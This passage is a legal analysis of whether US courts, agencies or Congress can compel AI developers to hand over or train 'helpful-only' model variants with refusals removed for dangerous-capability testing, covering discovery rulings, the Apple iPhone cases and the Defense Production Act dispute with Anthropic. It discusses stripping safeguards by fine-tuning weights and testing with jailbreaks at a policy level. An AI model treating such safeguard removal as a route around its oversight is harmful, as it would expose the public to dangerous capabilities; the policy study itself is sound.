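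The same California court decided how many of Claude's prompts and outputs Anthropic had to produce. The publishers wanted a sample large enough for a 5% margin of error. Anthropic argued that a 25% margin was enough and that producing 5 million prompt-output pairs would be too burdensome. The court settled on a margin of about 11.3% and ordered the 5 million pairs, according to the legal database Midpage. An objection about burden is therefore more likely to reduce a demand for existing material than to defeat it.

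Discovery can also extend to models that are still in development. In a lawsuit by the author Paul Tremblay and others, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Discovery Motions* (2025) required OpenAI to let the plaintiffs inspect pretraining data for unreleased GPT models, including one known as Orion. The order covered only models that OpenAI intended for production and had finished pretraining. It is modest authority because the judge was adopting a compromise that OpenAI had offered, and because it concerned data rather than a working model. It still gives some support to an order for any helpful-only version that a developer later makes for itself, because OpenAI had to disclose data only for models it had finished pretraining on its own schedule.

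At least one court has ordered discovery that mentions model weights. *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (2026) reports that the court in the Midjourney litigation required the studios to produce documents sufficient to show their own work on consumer image and video generators, "including training datasets, datasources, or model weights". A regulator could cite this order as a sign that courts regard weights as discoverable, but the phrase "sufficient to show" weakens the argument because a document describing the weights might be enough. The court also excluded tools that the studios did not intend for consumers, partly because of the burden.

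A lawsuit is less likely to force a developer to disclose information if the developer is not a party to it. Authors and publishers suing Meta asked OpenAI and Anthropic for documents and testimony, including on how well their models generate literary text. A magistrate judge refused the request in September 2026 (PayAuthors, *Magistrate judge denies bid by authors and publishers suing Meta*, 2026). Regulators therefore can't count on private lawsuits to learn what a model can do, though an agency's own investigation is different because the developer would usually be its subject.

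An existing settlement or court order might require a developer to keep its safeguards on. Anthropic agreed with the music publishers to maintain the guardrails it had already applied to its current models and products, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). A confidential test would probably not breach a commitment made to protect song lyrics, but anyone drafting an order for a safeguard-free model should check for such commitments and make an exception if necessary.

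### State laws and federal bills

A legislature could avoid these difficulties by expressly ordering developers to make test versions, but the main state laws on frontier AI do not appear to do so. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These duties do not directly require the developer to make a test version, but it could have to make one if its own framework promises helpful-only testing. Fortune (2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, has already accused OpenAI of failing to follow its framework when it launched a coding model. A developer can avoid the duty to make a test version by leaving such testing out of its framework.

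New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers (2026) in *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, takes effect at the same time. It adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An auditor may well want to see a helpful-only model, but the audit requirement does not in itself oblige a developer to train one.

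The bill in Congress that comes closest is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Developers would have to take part and give the Secretary of Energy, on request, the materials and information needed to run the programme, which may include code, training data and model weights. A developer that did not comply could not release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

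Those words would plainly cover a helpful-only model that a developer already has. The case for making a developer create one is weaker. The list of materials is not exhaustive, and the programme must use tests that match or exceed real jailbreaking techniques, so the department could argue that it needs a variant without refusals. But "provide" means handing something over, and a developer would have everything on the list anyway. The department might not need to win this argument, because once it had the weights, its own staff or contractors could fine-tune them to remove the refusals, if they had the skill and a court read the testing power to allow it.

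The bill has made little progress. As of June 2026, the latest action listed in Legisletter's *S. 2938* was the bill's referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025.

A newer Senate proposal may take a different route. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises Reuters' reporting on a draft under negotiation between Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. The draft would require developers to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge that decision in federal court. The senators had published no text by 14 September, so the exact wording of the duties was unknown. The power to block a release could give officials considerable leverage even if the law did not require developers to create anything, because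 a developer might make a helpful-only version to win approval. Klobuchar has said that any agreement must make developers work with government experts to verify and test models. To cover versions that a developer has not yet made, the senators will need a verb such as "train" or "modify", which the duties in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill lack.

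## All Writs Act orders to write software, and the Apple cases

When no statute requires a company to build something, the government can ask a judge to order it under the All Writs Act of 1789. In 2016 the FBI used the Act to demand that Apple write new software. The dispute is the closest American precedent for an order to train a model without refusals, but it ended before any court settled what the Act allows.

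### What the Act covers

A writ is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. The U.S. Code's section on *Writs* (2017) allows a federal court to issue any writ that is "necessary or appropriate in aid of" its jurisdiction and "agreeable to the usages and principles of law".

The main difficulty for a regulator is that the All Writs Act only lets courts issue orders "in aid of" their jurisdiction. An agency cannot issue such an order itself, and a judge can issue one only to support an existing matter, such as a lawsuit, a search warrant or an earlier order. In *Syngenta Crop Protection v. Henson* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court held that defendants could not use the Act to move a lawsuit from state to federal court, because the Act does not give a federal court jurisdiction it otherwise lacks. An official who only wants to know what a new model can do has no existing matter for an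 order to support.

The Act also doesn't override a statute that specifically addresses the issue at hand, under a Supreme Court rule cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Court-Ordered Access to Smart Phones*. This rule would make it harder for an agency to use the Act to expand its own powers. Section 6(b), for example, lets the FTC demand reports and written answers, and a judge would probably refuse to add a working model to that list.

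Agencies can still ask courts for orders under the All Writs Act. In *FTC v. Dean Foods* (1966), the Supreme Court let the FTC seek an order to stop a merger while the agency held hearings, because the merger might have frustrated the appeals court's later review. In *A.A.R.P. v. Trump* (2025), the justices relied partly on the Act when they stopped the government from deporting a group of Venezuelan detainees while the litigation continued. Both cases involved orders to preserve the status quo. By analogy, a court hearing a dispute over a helpful-only model could probably forbid the developer to delete it until the case was over, but an order to train a new model would go much further.

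### The New York Telephone factors

In 1976 the FBI was investigating an illegal gambling business that used two telephones on East 14th Street in New York. A federal court authorised agents to install pen registers, devices that record the numbers dialled but not the conversation, and ordered the New York Telephone Company to help. The company told the agents which wires to look for but refused to lease them the spare lines they needed to install the devices inconspicuously. The agents spent four days searching the neighbourhood and found nowhere to run their own cables without alerting the gamblers.

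In *United States v. New York Telephone Co* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the order by five votes to four. The majority held that the Act can reach people who have done nothing wrong and are not parties to the case, if they are in a position to frustrate a court's order. It added that "unreasonable burdens may not be imposed". Later courts have drawn three factors from its reasoning:

- **Closeness to the matter.** The lower court had found probable cause to believe that criminals were using the company's own facilities, and were doing so continuously. The company was also a highly regulated utility with a duty to serve the public.
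- **Burden.** Compliance took minimal effort and did not disrupt the business, and the FBI had to pay the going rate. The company used pen registers itself to check bills and detect fraud, so it could hardly find them offensive.
- **Necessity.** The majority saw "no conceivable way" to carry out the surveillance without the company.

The majority also considered Congress's intent. It found that Congress regarded pen registers as a permissible tool, and noted that a 1970 law already required courts to order telephone companies to help with wiretaps, which are far more intrusive. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption* treats consistency with Congress's intent as a separate test, alongside burden and necessity. The Supreme Court did not explain how much weight each consideration deserves, so judges have considerable freedom in applying them to a new technology.

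Justice John Paul Stevens, in dissent, thought the majority had confused the court's work with the government's. He argued that a writ must help the court perform its own functions, and that a court's jurisdiction does not depend on whether an investigation succeeds. The majority called the distinction specious. As a result, a valid warrant is enough for the Act to apply, even if only the investigators benefit.

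### From telephone switches to a lumber mill

Lower courts soon applied the decision to call tracing, which identifies where an incoming call comes from. *In the Matter of the Application of the United States* (Seitz, 1979), a ruling by the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, allowed judges to order a telephone company to trace calls but required them to hear the company's objections about burden first. The Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, upheld a similar order against Mountain Bell in 1980.

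The Mountain Bell case is useful to a government lawyer because the work included programming. The company's staff had to instruct the computers that ran some of its exchanges to detect calls to particular numbers. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Ninth Circuit found the assistance substantially similar to what the Supreme Court had approved in 1977, and the order provided for payment. But the switches could already trace calls, and the staff only had to set them to do it. That is closer to turning off a model's filter than to training a new model. The Ninth Circuit also warned that it was not approving the wholesale imposition of duties on third parties.

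In *The Company v. United States* (2003), the FBI wanted to listen to conversations in a car through the car's built-in emergency and navigation system, which an unnamed company operated. While the agents listened, the customer could not use the system normally, even to call for help. The Ninth Circuit ruled against the FBI under the wiretap statute rather than the All Writs Act. The wiretap statute expressly requires companies to assist, but with "a minimum of interference" with their services, and the surveillance had disabled the service almost completely. A developer would find it hard to argue that a test variant causes similar interference, because the variant can run separately while customers continue to use the public product.

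The most relevant appeals decision for a safety regulator concerns Plum Creek, a lumber company. In January 1978, inspectors from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) visited its mills in Montana. They wanted workers to wear small devices that measured noise and air contaminants, but the company forbade it. OSHA obtained warrants, and its inspectors asked 22 workers to wear the devices despite the ban. Sixteen refused. Six agreed, but three changed shifts and the other three provided too little data for a conclusion.

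OSHA then asked for a court order to make the company drop its policy. The trial judge thought a reasonable employer would allow the devices, but found no law requiring Plum Creek to do so. The Ninth Circuit agreed. Kilkenny (1979), in *Plum Creek Lumber Company v. Hutton*, wrote that the All Writs Act lets a court order a third party to give investigators technical help that is not burdensome, but does not give the court a "roving commission" to make a company under investigation accept extra risks. There was some evidence that the devices could distract workers or catch in machinery, and Plum Creek would have paid for any accident.

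The inspectors also had alternatives. They could place a monitor near a noisy machine, or wear the device themselves and follow a worker. OSHA said inspections would take five times as long without the workers' help, but the court held that the Act does not require a company to take risks "not otherwise demanded by law" to make an investigation more efficient.

*Plum Creek* is a serious obstacle to using the Act for AI testing. OSHA lost even though it had a valid warrant, a safety purpose and a test that the courts considered reasonable. The decision also binds federal trial courts in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. The government's best reply is that OSHA could have measured the noise in another way, whereas testing the public version of a model may reveal nothing about a capability that its safeguards block.

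### The San Bernardino iPhone

On 2 December 2015 two attackers killed 14 people and injured 22 in San Bernardino, California. Investigators recovered an iPhone 5c that one of them had used. They had legal authority to search it but did not know the passcode, and the phone could be set to erase its data after ten wrong guesses. On 16 February 2016 Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym (2016) ordered Apple to provide "reasonable technical assistance". The order required three functions, which in practice meant new software for the phone:

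1. Bypass or disable the automatic erasure.
2. Let the FBI submit guesses electronically instead of typing each one by hand.
3. Remove the delays that the phone imposed between wrong guesses.

The FBI would then guess the passcode. The Congressional Research Service estimated that trying every possibility would take about 13 minutes for a four-digit code, 22 hours for a six-digit code, and more than 500,000 years for an eight-character password mixing letters and numbers. Apple could therefore have complied in full without the FBI getting in. The FBI needed Apple because an iPhone checks for the company's cryptographic signature before it runs operating software, and only Apple could sign the new version.

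The order included several protections. The software was to run in the phone's temporary memory and carry that phone's unique identifier, so it would not work on another device. Apple could keep the phone on its own premises and let the FBI send guesses remotely. Pym also allowed Apple to use a different method if the government agreed, asked it to state its reasonable costs, and gave it five business days to object that the work was too burdensome. But Pym issued the order before hearing from Apple.

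Apple asked the court to cancel the order. The company estimated that six to ten engineers would have to spend a substantial part of their time on the software for two to four weeks, according to MacRumors' *Apple Files Official Motion to Vacate Court Order* (2016). If they worked on it full time, that would total 12 to 40 weeks of one engineer's time. The work included writing, documenting and testing new code, and logging the whole process. Apple expected to need a permanent team if similar orders followed. It also argued that forcing it to write code violated the First Amendment.

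Much of Apple's objection came from a fear that other investigators would demand the software too, and that criminals might obtain it. The Congressional Research Service considered the danger real, because an employee could leak the code and someone might replace the identifier that tied it to one phone.

In its *Government's Reply in Support of Motion to Compel* (March 2016), the U.S. Department of Justice called the order modest because it applied to a single iPhone and let Apple choose the least burdensome way to comply. The department compared Apple's estimate of the work required, at most ten people for four weeks, with the company's workforce of more than 100,000. It also blamed Apple's design and marketing decisions for making the phone so hard to search.

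The government had the better argument about labour, but Apple had good reason to worry about repeated orders. It had just told another judge, in Brooklyn, about nine federal requests since October 2015, covering twelve devices. Most of those requests did not call for software as elaborate as in the San Bernardino case, but they showed that the FBI's interest in locked iPhones extended well beyond it.

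No court resolved the argument. On 21 March, the day before the hearing, the government asked for a delay because an outside party might be able to unlock the phone. A case summary by Choi (2017) records that the government reported success on 28 March and that Pym cancelled the order the next day. Apple never had to write the software, and the cancelled order is weak authority for anyone seeking a similar one. The government's success without Apple also undermined the claim prosecutors had made in good faith a few weeks earlier that only Apple could help.

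### The Brooklyn iPhone

Another magistrate judge, James Orenstein, had meanwhile rejected an All Writs application about a different phone. Agents had seized it from Jun Feng, a suspected methamphetamine dealer who later pleaded guilty to conspiracy. The government asked for different things in the two cases, though commentators often discuss them together.

| | Brooklyn | San Bernardino |
|---|---|---|
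| Phone | iPhone 5s running iOS 7 | iPhone 5c running iOS 9 |
| What the government wanted | Apple to bypass the passcode by a method it already had | Apple to write and sign new software |
| Apple's record | Had helped with such requests at least 70 times | Had apparently never received such an order |
| Ruling | Refused on 29 February 2016, after argument | Granted on 16 February 2016, before Apple responded |
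| How it ended | Government appealed, then obtained the passcode | Government got in without Apple, and the judge cancelled the order |

In Brooklyn the government stressed that it was not asking Apple to "develop a technical capability that Apple does not already possess". In the terms used for AI models, the Brooklyn demand was closer to compelled production, although Apple's staff would still have had to extract the data, while the San Bernardino demand was compelled creation. Orenstein's *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc* (2016) noted this contrast and described the San Bernardino demand as one to "create a brand new product". Orenstein still denied the Brooklyn request, although it was the easier of the two.

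Orenstein readily found that the order would aid the court's jurisdiction and was "necessary or appropriate" in the Act's sense, but he denied the application because the order was not "agreeable to the usages and principles of law". The government read those words as permitting any order that Congress had not expressly or implicitly prohibited. Orenstein rejected this argument for two reasons.

The first came from the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994, which requires telephone carriers to design their systems so that police with a court order can intercept calls. CALEA exempts "information services" and generally does not make carriers decrypt their customers' messages. Apple argued that products such as iTunes and iMessage made it an information service. The government replied that CALEA covers data in transit, whereas Feng's data was stored on a phone. Orenstein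 answered that other statutes deal with stored data, and that together they form a comprehensive scheme. Since none of them made Apple unlock phones, he concluded, Congress had implicitly decided that it should not have to. He admitted that this was "a close call".

Orenstein's second reason applied even if no statute prohibited the order. Congress had debated access to encrypted data for years without giving the government the power it wanted. Orenstein imagined a president proposing such a law and every member of Congress voting against it. On the government's reading, a court could still grant the power the next day, because Congress had rejected the bill but not passed a ban. He thought this absurd, and doubted that the Constitution would let courts give the executive a power that Congress had refused. On the day the government applied for the order, the FBI's director had told a Senate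 committee that the administration was not seeking legislation.

This part of the opinion is open to challenge. Congress fails to pass bills for many reasons, and Orenstein accepted that inaction alone proves little. He relied on the fuller record of hearings and proposals, but that record also includes three bills introduced in 2015 that would have stopped the government from compelling this kind of help, and Congress had not passed those either. A judge could as easily infer that Congress had left the matter to the courts.

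Orenstein also applied the *New York Telephone* factors, in case a higher court disagreed with him about the statute. He found that Apple was not closely enough connected to the crime, because Feng owned the phone and Apple's licence for the software on it had nothing to do with selling drugs. The government argued that Apple was thwarting the search, but Orenstein distinguished obstructing an investigation from declining to help with one.

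Judge Orenstein accepted that the direct cost of unlocking one phone was not unreasonable, but he also counted as burdens the diversion of staff over many requests, the harm to Apple's reputation, and the interference with its freedom to decide what kind of company to be. He asked the government whether a court could make a drug company supply lethal injections against its conscience, and the government answered only that it would depend on the circumstances. Prosecutors had also told another Brooklyn court that homeland security investigators had technology for bypassing iPhone passcodes, and Orenstein found their statements about whether they needed Apple's help too inconsistent to rely on.

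Orenstein's decision does not bind other judges. In 2014 a magistrate judge in Manhattan had ordered a manufacturer to try to unlock a phone, writing in a short opinion that such help was generally not burdensome. The government appealed against Orenstein's decision on 7 March 2016, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc*. The government dropped the request in April after someone supplied the passcode, so the appeal produced no ruling on the Act.

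### Finding a case for the court to aid

A dangerous capability evaluation usually takes place before anyone has committed a crime or filed a lawsuit. In both Apple cases, by contrast, agents already had a particular phone and legal authority to search it. A regulator would need a comparably specific target and legal authority to examine it.

An All Writs Act order for a safeguard-free model would fit best in a criminal investigation. Suppose investigators suspect someone of using an AI model to plan an attack and have a warrant for records on the developer's servers. They might argue that they need a version without safeguards to interpret those records or reproduce what the suspect saw. Even then, a judge could ask why the records alone were not enough. The warrant would also limit the questions investigators could put to the model, so they could not use the case to study its abilities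 in general.

The Supreme Court reinforced that limit in *Shoop v. Twyford* (2022). A prisoner on Ohio's death row wanted the state to take him to a hospital for a brain scan that he hoped would help his federal case. The Court refused because he had not shown that the case could make use of the evidence. By the same reasoning, a judge is unlikely to order access to a model just because the results might be informative. The government would have to identify a question that the court must decide, or a warrant that the government cannot otherwise carry out.

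An agency could instead obtain an administrative warrant, as OSHA did, or ask a court to enforce a subpoena. Either would give the court a proceeding that an order under the Act could aid. But *Plum Creek* shows that a warrant to inspect does not oblige the company to accept every useful inspection method. And if a subpoena covers only documents that already exist, using the Act to demand a new model would expand the subpoena rather than enforce it.

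Courts may grant such orders without the public learning of them. In *Forbes Media v. United States* (2023), journalists sought records of All Writs orders requiring the travel company Sabre to report fugitives' bookings in real time. The Ninth Circuit found no public right to see such records while an investigation continued. A developer that receives a sealed order may therefore have little recent precedent to consult, even if other companies have fought similar demands.

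### Applying the factors to a helpful-only model

An AI developer is in some ways more closely connected to the matter than Apple was. Apple had sold the phone and no longer controlled it, whereas a developer usually runs its model on its own or rented servers and can see how customers use it. If criminals were using the model continuously, the developer would resemble the telephone company whose lines served the gamblers. However, the developer is not a public utility, and the comparison fails if the government is only worried about what a future user might do.

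The developer may also be the target of the investigation, as Plum Creek was. A court sometimes has more power over a target than over a bystander. In *United States v. Apple MacPro Computer* (2017), the Third Circuit upheld an All Writs order requiring a suspect to decrypt hard drives that police had seized under a warrant. The suspect's closeness to the case counted in favour of the order. But the files on those drives already existed, and decrypting them created no new danger. *Plum Creek* protects a company from new risks, and a safeguard-free variant could create serious ones.

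The burden depends on whether the variant already exists. A developer that uses a helpful-only model for its own research is much like the telephone company, which used pen registers in its own business. The developer can hardly call the model itself offensive, and may already have given CAISI or another tester access to it. That cooperation would not prevent a later objection. Apple had unlocked phones at least 70 times before it objected, and Orenstein still accepted the objection as sincere. Even so, a government's strongest All Writs demand would be for supervised access to an existing model, with a valid warrant and payment for the developer's time.

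If the developer would have to train the variant, the labour may be a weaker objection than it first appears, because a short fine-tuning run could take fewer hours than writing the software the FBI wanted from Apple. The danger is a stronger objection. Apple could design its software to work on one phone, but anyone who obtained the weights of a helpful-only model could run it elsewhere and ask it anything. An order could reduce that risk by keeping the model on the developer's servers and requiring its deletion after the test. That would probably not satisfy a court that followed *Plum Creek*, since the developer would still have to take on a risk that no statute imposes.

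The government's case could be strongest on necessity. Only the developer has the weights of a closed model, so nobody else can remove its refusals directly. Testing the model with its refusals in place may also reveal nothing, as when GPT-6 Astra refused every request in SecureBio's DNA-screening test. This argument is better than OSHA's complaint about slow inspections. The government would still have to explain why it could not use the developer's own test records, an existing checkpoint or a jailbreak. If the developer has published the weights, the government can fine-tune the model itself and would struggle to show that it needs help.

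Congress's intentions are harder to read for AI than for encryption. CALEA covers the interception of communications, not the testing of models, so its exemptions would give a developer little help. If a court followed Orenstein, the developer could point to the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which would have required companies to provide models for testing but has not become law. One stalled bill is weaker evidence of Congress's intent than two decades of hearings on encryption. The developer could add that Executive Order 14409 disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance of frontier models, much as the FBI's director said in 2015 that he had no plan to seek legislation. Testing is different from licensing and preclearance, but a judge might still ask why the government is seeking a power from the court that Congress has not yet granted.

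## The Defense Production Act and the Pentagon's demand to Anthropic

A developer resisting an All Writs order can argue that Congress never gave the government the power it is claiming. That argument is weaker against Title I of the Defense Production Act, which expressly lets the president make companies accept and carry out work for the national defence. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, threatened to use the Act against Anthropic.

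Hegseth's demand was about the military's use of Claude, not testing, and the government never issued an order under the Act. The episode is still relevant to testing because it led lawyers to examine whether Title I covers only products a company already supplies or also products it would have to create.

### The three powers in Title I

The powers are all in one provision, 50 U.S.C. 4511(a). The first, priority, lets the president require a company to perform contracts he considers "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" ahead of its other work. Officials call such a contract a rated order. It could require an AI developer to serve a government agency before other customers when computing capacity is short. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, calls priority the Act's "workhorse" and notes that agencies use it regularly,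 including for software.

The second power, compelled acceptance, lets the president "require acceptance and performance" of these contracts by anyone he finds capable of performing them. The power's statutory purpose is to assure that defence contracts take priority over others. A developer can therefore argue that the power only stops a supplier from turning the government away in favour of other customers, and has little to do with a model that the supplier offers to nobody.

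The third power lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" in whatever manner and on whatever conditions he considers necessary or appropriate for national defence. During the Korean War, the government used it to divide aluminium, copper and other scarce materials between military and civilian production. In the coronavirus pandemic, the Trump and Biden administrations redirected medical supplies, vaccines and test kits.

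The wording on allocation is very broad, but James Baker, a former chief judge of the federal appeals court for the armed forces, has documented that the government has hardly used the power since the Korean War. According to Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, Baker describes the language as the sort that executive branch lawyers "sneak into legislation when no one is watching". Courts have had few chances to decide how far the power extends.

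Wilfully disobeying an order under Title I is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Charlie Bullock, who has analysed how the Act applies to AI, expects that a developer would comply under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order. If the court is slow, the developer may have trained the safeguard-free variant or given access to it before a judge considers whether the order was lawful.

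### The threat of 24 February 2026

The military already had a version of Claude with fewer safeguards than the public one. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users that the department had used since March 2025. Claude Gov's monitoring software scored prompts for risk but could not block answers, and Anthropic could not see the scores. The department's usage policy was also looser. It permitted offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

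In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and the company believed that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote existing surveillance law.

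Both restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the department used the model. Removing the restrictions would not have required its engineers to change the weights or even a filter, so Hegseth's demand would have required less technical work than any of the test variants on the ladder.

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, the department would designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work. Hegseth warned that the department might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide its services without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation, which the department formalised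 in early March.

Anthropic challenged three government actions in the California court: Trump's directive, Hegseth's directive and the formal designation. None of them was an order under the Defense Production Act, so the court did not have to decide what Title I allows.

The court remarked that the two threats were hard to reconcile, because an order under the Act would have meant that Anthropic was essential to national security, while the designation treated it as a danger. A developer could use the same point against a later order, especially as Hegseth had said at the meeting that the department had many other vendors. But it would not be a complete defence, because the Act does not require the president to show that only one company can do the work.

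Anthropic continued to give the government voluntary access to its models during the dispute. It briefed several agencies on Mythos, its most capable hacking model, before making it available outside the company in April, and later gave government partners access while the government was defending the designation in court.

### Two lawsuits over the designation

The department had relied on two procurement statutes, and Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, exclusive power to review decisions under one of them. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, and it won in California and lost in Washington. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes at length from the 2–1 appeals ruling.

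| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252, on national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk that the statute covers | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Ruling | For Anthropic on most claims, 27 August 2026 | Against Anthropic, 25 September 2026 |
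| Reason for the government's action | Unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its advocacy |
| Effect | Set this designation aside | Left this designation in force |

The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the majority had given the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided on the request by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since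 2018.

If the appeals ruling survives, the government may not need the Defense Production Act to pressure a developer. It could make access to a helpful-only model a term of its contracts and exclude a supplier that refused. The majority held that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so a developer's good motives would not protect it. A government lawyer might argue that refusal training is a clearer case under that law than a usage policy, because it makes the product itself deny some requests.

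Judge Karen Henderson, in dissent, read "manipulate" as covering only subversive and deceptive acts. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. But excluding a supplier punishes it without giving testers a model, and the threat puts little pressure on a developer that does not want defence work.

### Changing the terms or changing the model

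The day after Hegseth's threat, Rozenshtein wrote that the government might demand the existing Claude without the contractual restrictions, or might demand that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove the safety restrictions from the model itself.

The government has a good argument for the first demand, because the model's weights and abilities would stay the same and only the terms would change. The allocation power expressly covers the "conditions" on which a company provides its services. Anthropic could reply that its restrictions are part of the service it sells and that it offers nobody Claude without them, so the government is asking for a new product. Bullock does not think either side has "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation language arguably favours the government.

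The California court's later findings somewhat strengthen the government's position. Anthropic's evidence showed that the restrictions were purely contractual and that it could not enforce them technically. It is hard to argue that a model without the restrictions is a different product when the supplier cannot tell which one the customer is using.

Retraining is much easier to describe as making a new product. In the California case, Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it cannot update Claude like ordinary software and must train a new model to replace the old one. Anthropic was showing that it could not sabotage a model already on the department's systems, but another developer could use similar evidence to argue that a fine-tune without refusals is also a new model.

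The government's best textual answer is the Act's definition of "services", which includes work on the "development" of a critical technology item. On that reading, the government would be ordering training, which is a service, rather than a product that does not yet exist. The argument has some force against a company that already trains special versions for customers. Anthropic made Claude Gov for national security users, and a government lawyer could say that training a test variant is the same kind of work.

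But the definition establishes only that development counts as a service, not that a company must perform a service it does not offer. "Allocate" also sounds like a power to distribute existing capacity, as the government did with copper and vaccines. The definition therefore gives limited support to an order for a new fine-tune. An order for an existing helpful-only model would hardly depend on the definition, because the developer has already developed the model.

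Rozenshtein compares forced retraining with the FBI's demands on Apple. He argues that the government would have a stronger legal case for forced retraining, because the Defense Production Act expressly grants a power to compel, while the All Writs Act, which the government invoked against Apple, only fills gaps. He thinks courts may still be reluctant to make a company build something fundamentally at odds with its own product.

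### Products that a company does not ordinarily supply

The disagreement over whether Title I can make a company produce something new began well before AI. According to Baker, agencies including the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency think the government can force a company to accept a contract for a product it does not ordinarily make.

Baker doubts that the text goes that far. If Congress meant to give the government that power, he writes, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". His reading seems the better one. The acceptance power exists to give defence contracts priority over other contracts, and a company cannot put defence orders ahead of others for a product it doesn't sell to anyone. The major questions doctrine also supports caution about reading the power broadly, and after *Loper Bright* the agencies' long-held view can at most help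 persuade a judge.

Baker's reading is a serious objection to an order for a new fine-tune, but a much weaker objection to an order for a helpful-only model that already exists. The broader view would support both orders, but a government that wants only the existing model would be unwise to rely on that view.

The regulations that implement Title I partly support Baker. Under 15 C.F.R. 700.13(c), a company may reject a rated order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. A developer that has never made a helpful-only model could rely directly on this exception. It would not help Anthropic much against an order for Mythos with its filters relaxed, because the company already supplies that version to vetted customers.

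A helpful-only model that already exists is harder to classify. Developers lend such models to outside testers, and a government lawyer would call that supplying the models. A developer might answer that it lends a research tool under an agreement and has never offered it for sale. The same regulation also lets a company reject an order for an item it produces only for its own use, if it has filled no orders for that item in the previous two years. That exception fits a model that only the developer's staff have used. It also gives developers a reason not to share helpful-only models with outsiders, since sharing may weaken their grounds for refusing a later order.

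The Commerce Department can override both exceptions. The government's AI testing centre, CAISI, is part of the same department, so officials who wanted a variant would not have to persuade a separate agency to lift an exception. The override matters most for an existing model. For a new fine-tune, it would remove the regulatory defence but would not answer Baker's objection, because a department cannot use a regulation to expand the powers that Congress gave the president.

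The same regulation also lets a company reject an order from a buyer who will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". A developer that requires every tester to work on its own servers, under supervision, could argue that these are its established terms. If that argument succeeded, the developer could accept an order for access but refuse to hand over a copy of the weights, unless the Commerce Department directed otherwise.

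### Whether testing promotes the national defence

The Act's definition of national defence includes military production, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Recent presidents have interpreted it broadly. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) lists $42 million for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, up to $425 million for 13 coal-fired power plants, and a plan to expand a Texas oil refinery. In April 2026 President Trump justified support for gas projects by finding that gas capacity was critical to American defence operations. Grabow's *The Defense Production Act* (2026) criticises administrations of both parties for an "ever-expanding definition of national defense".

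If a pipeline qualifies, tests of whether a model could help someone shut down the power grid, design a biological weapon, or break into military networks should qualify easily. A test of whether a chatbot gives teenagers harmful advice would be much harder to justify. This holds whether or not the variant already exists, because the purpose of the test is the same.

However, the energy projects are weaker precedents than they look. They mostly involve subsidies that companies wanted, so those companies had no reason to challenge the president's definition in court, whereas a developer facing a compulsory order would have good reason to. A court would probably still give the president considerable latitude. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend Anthropic's designation in April, it was reluctant to manage how the department obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict",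 according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

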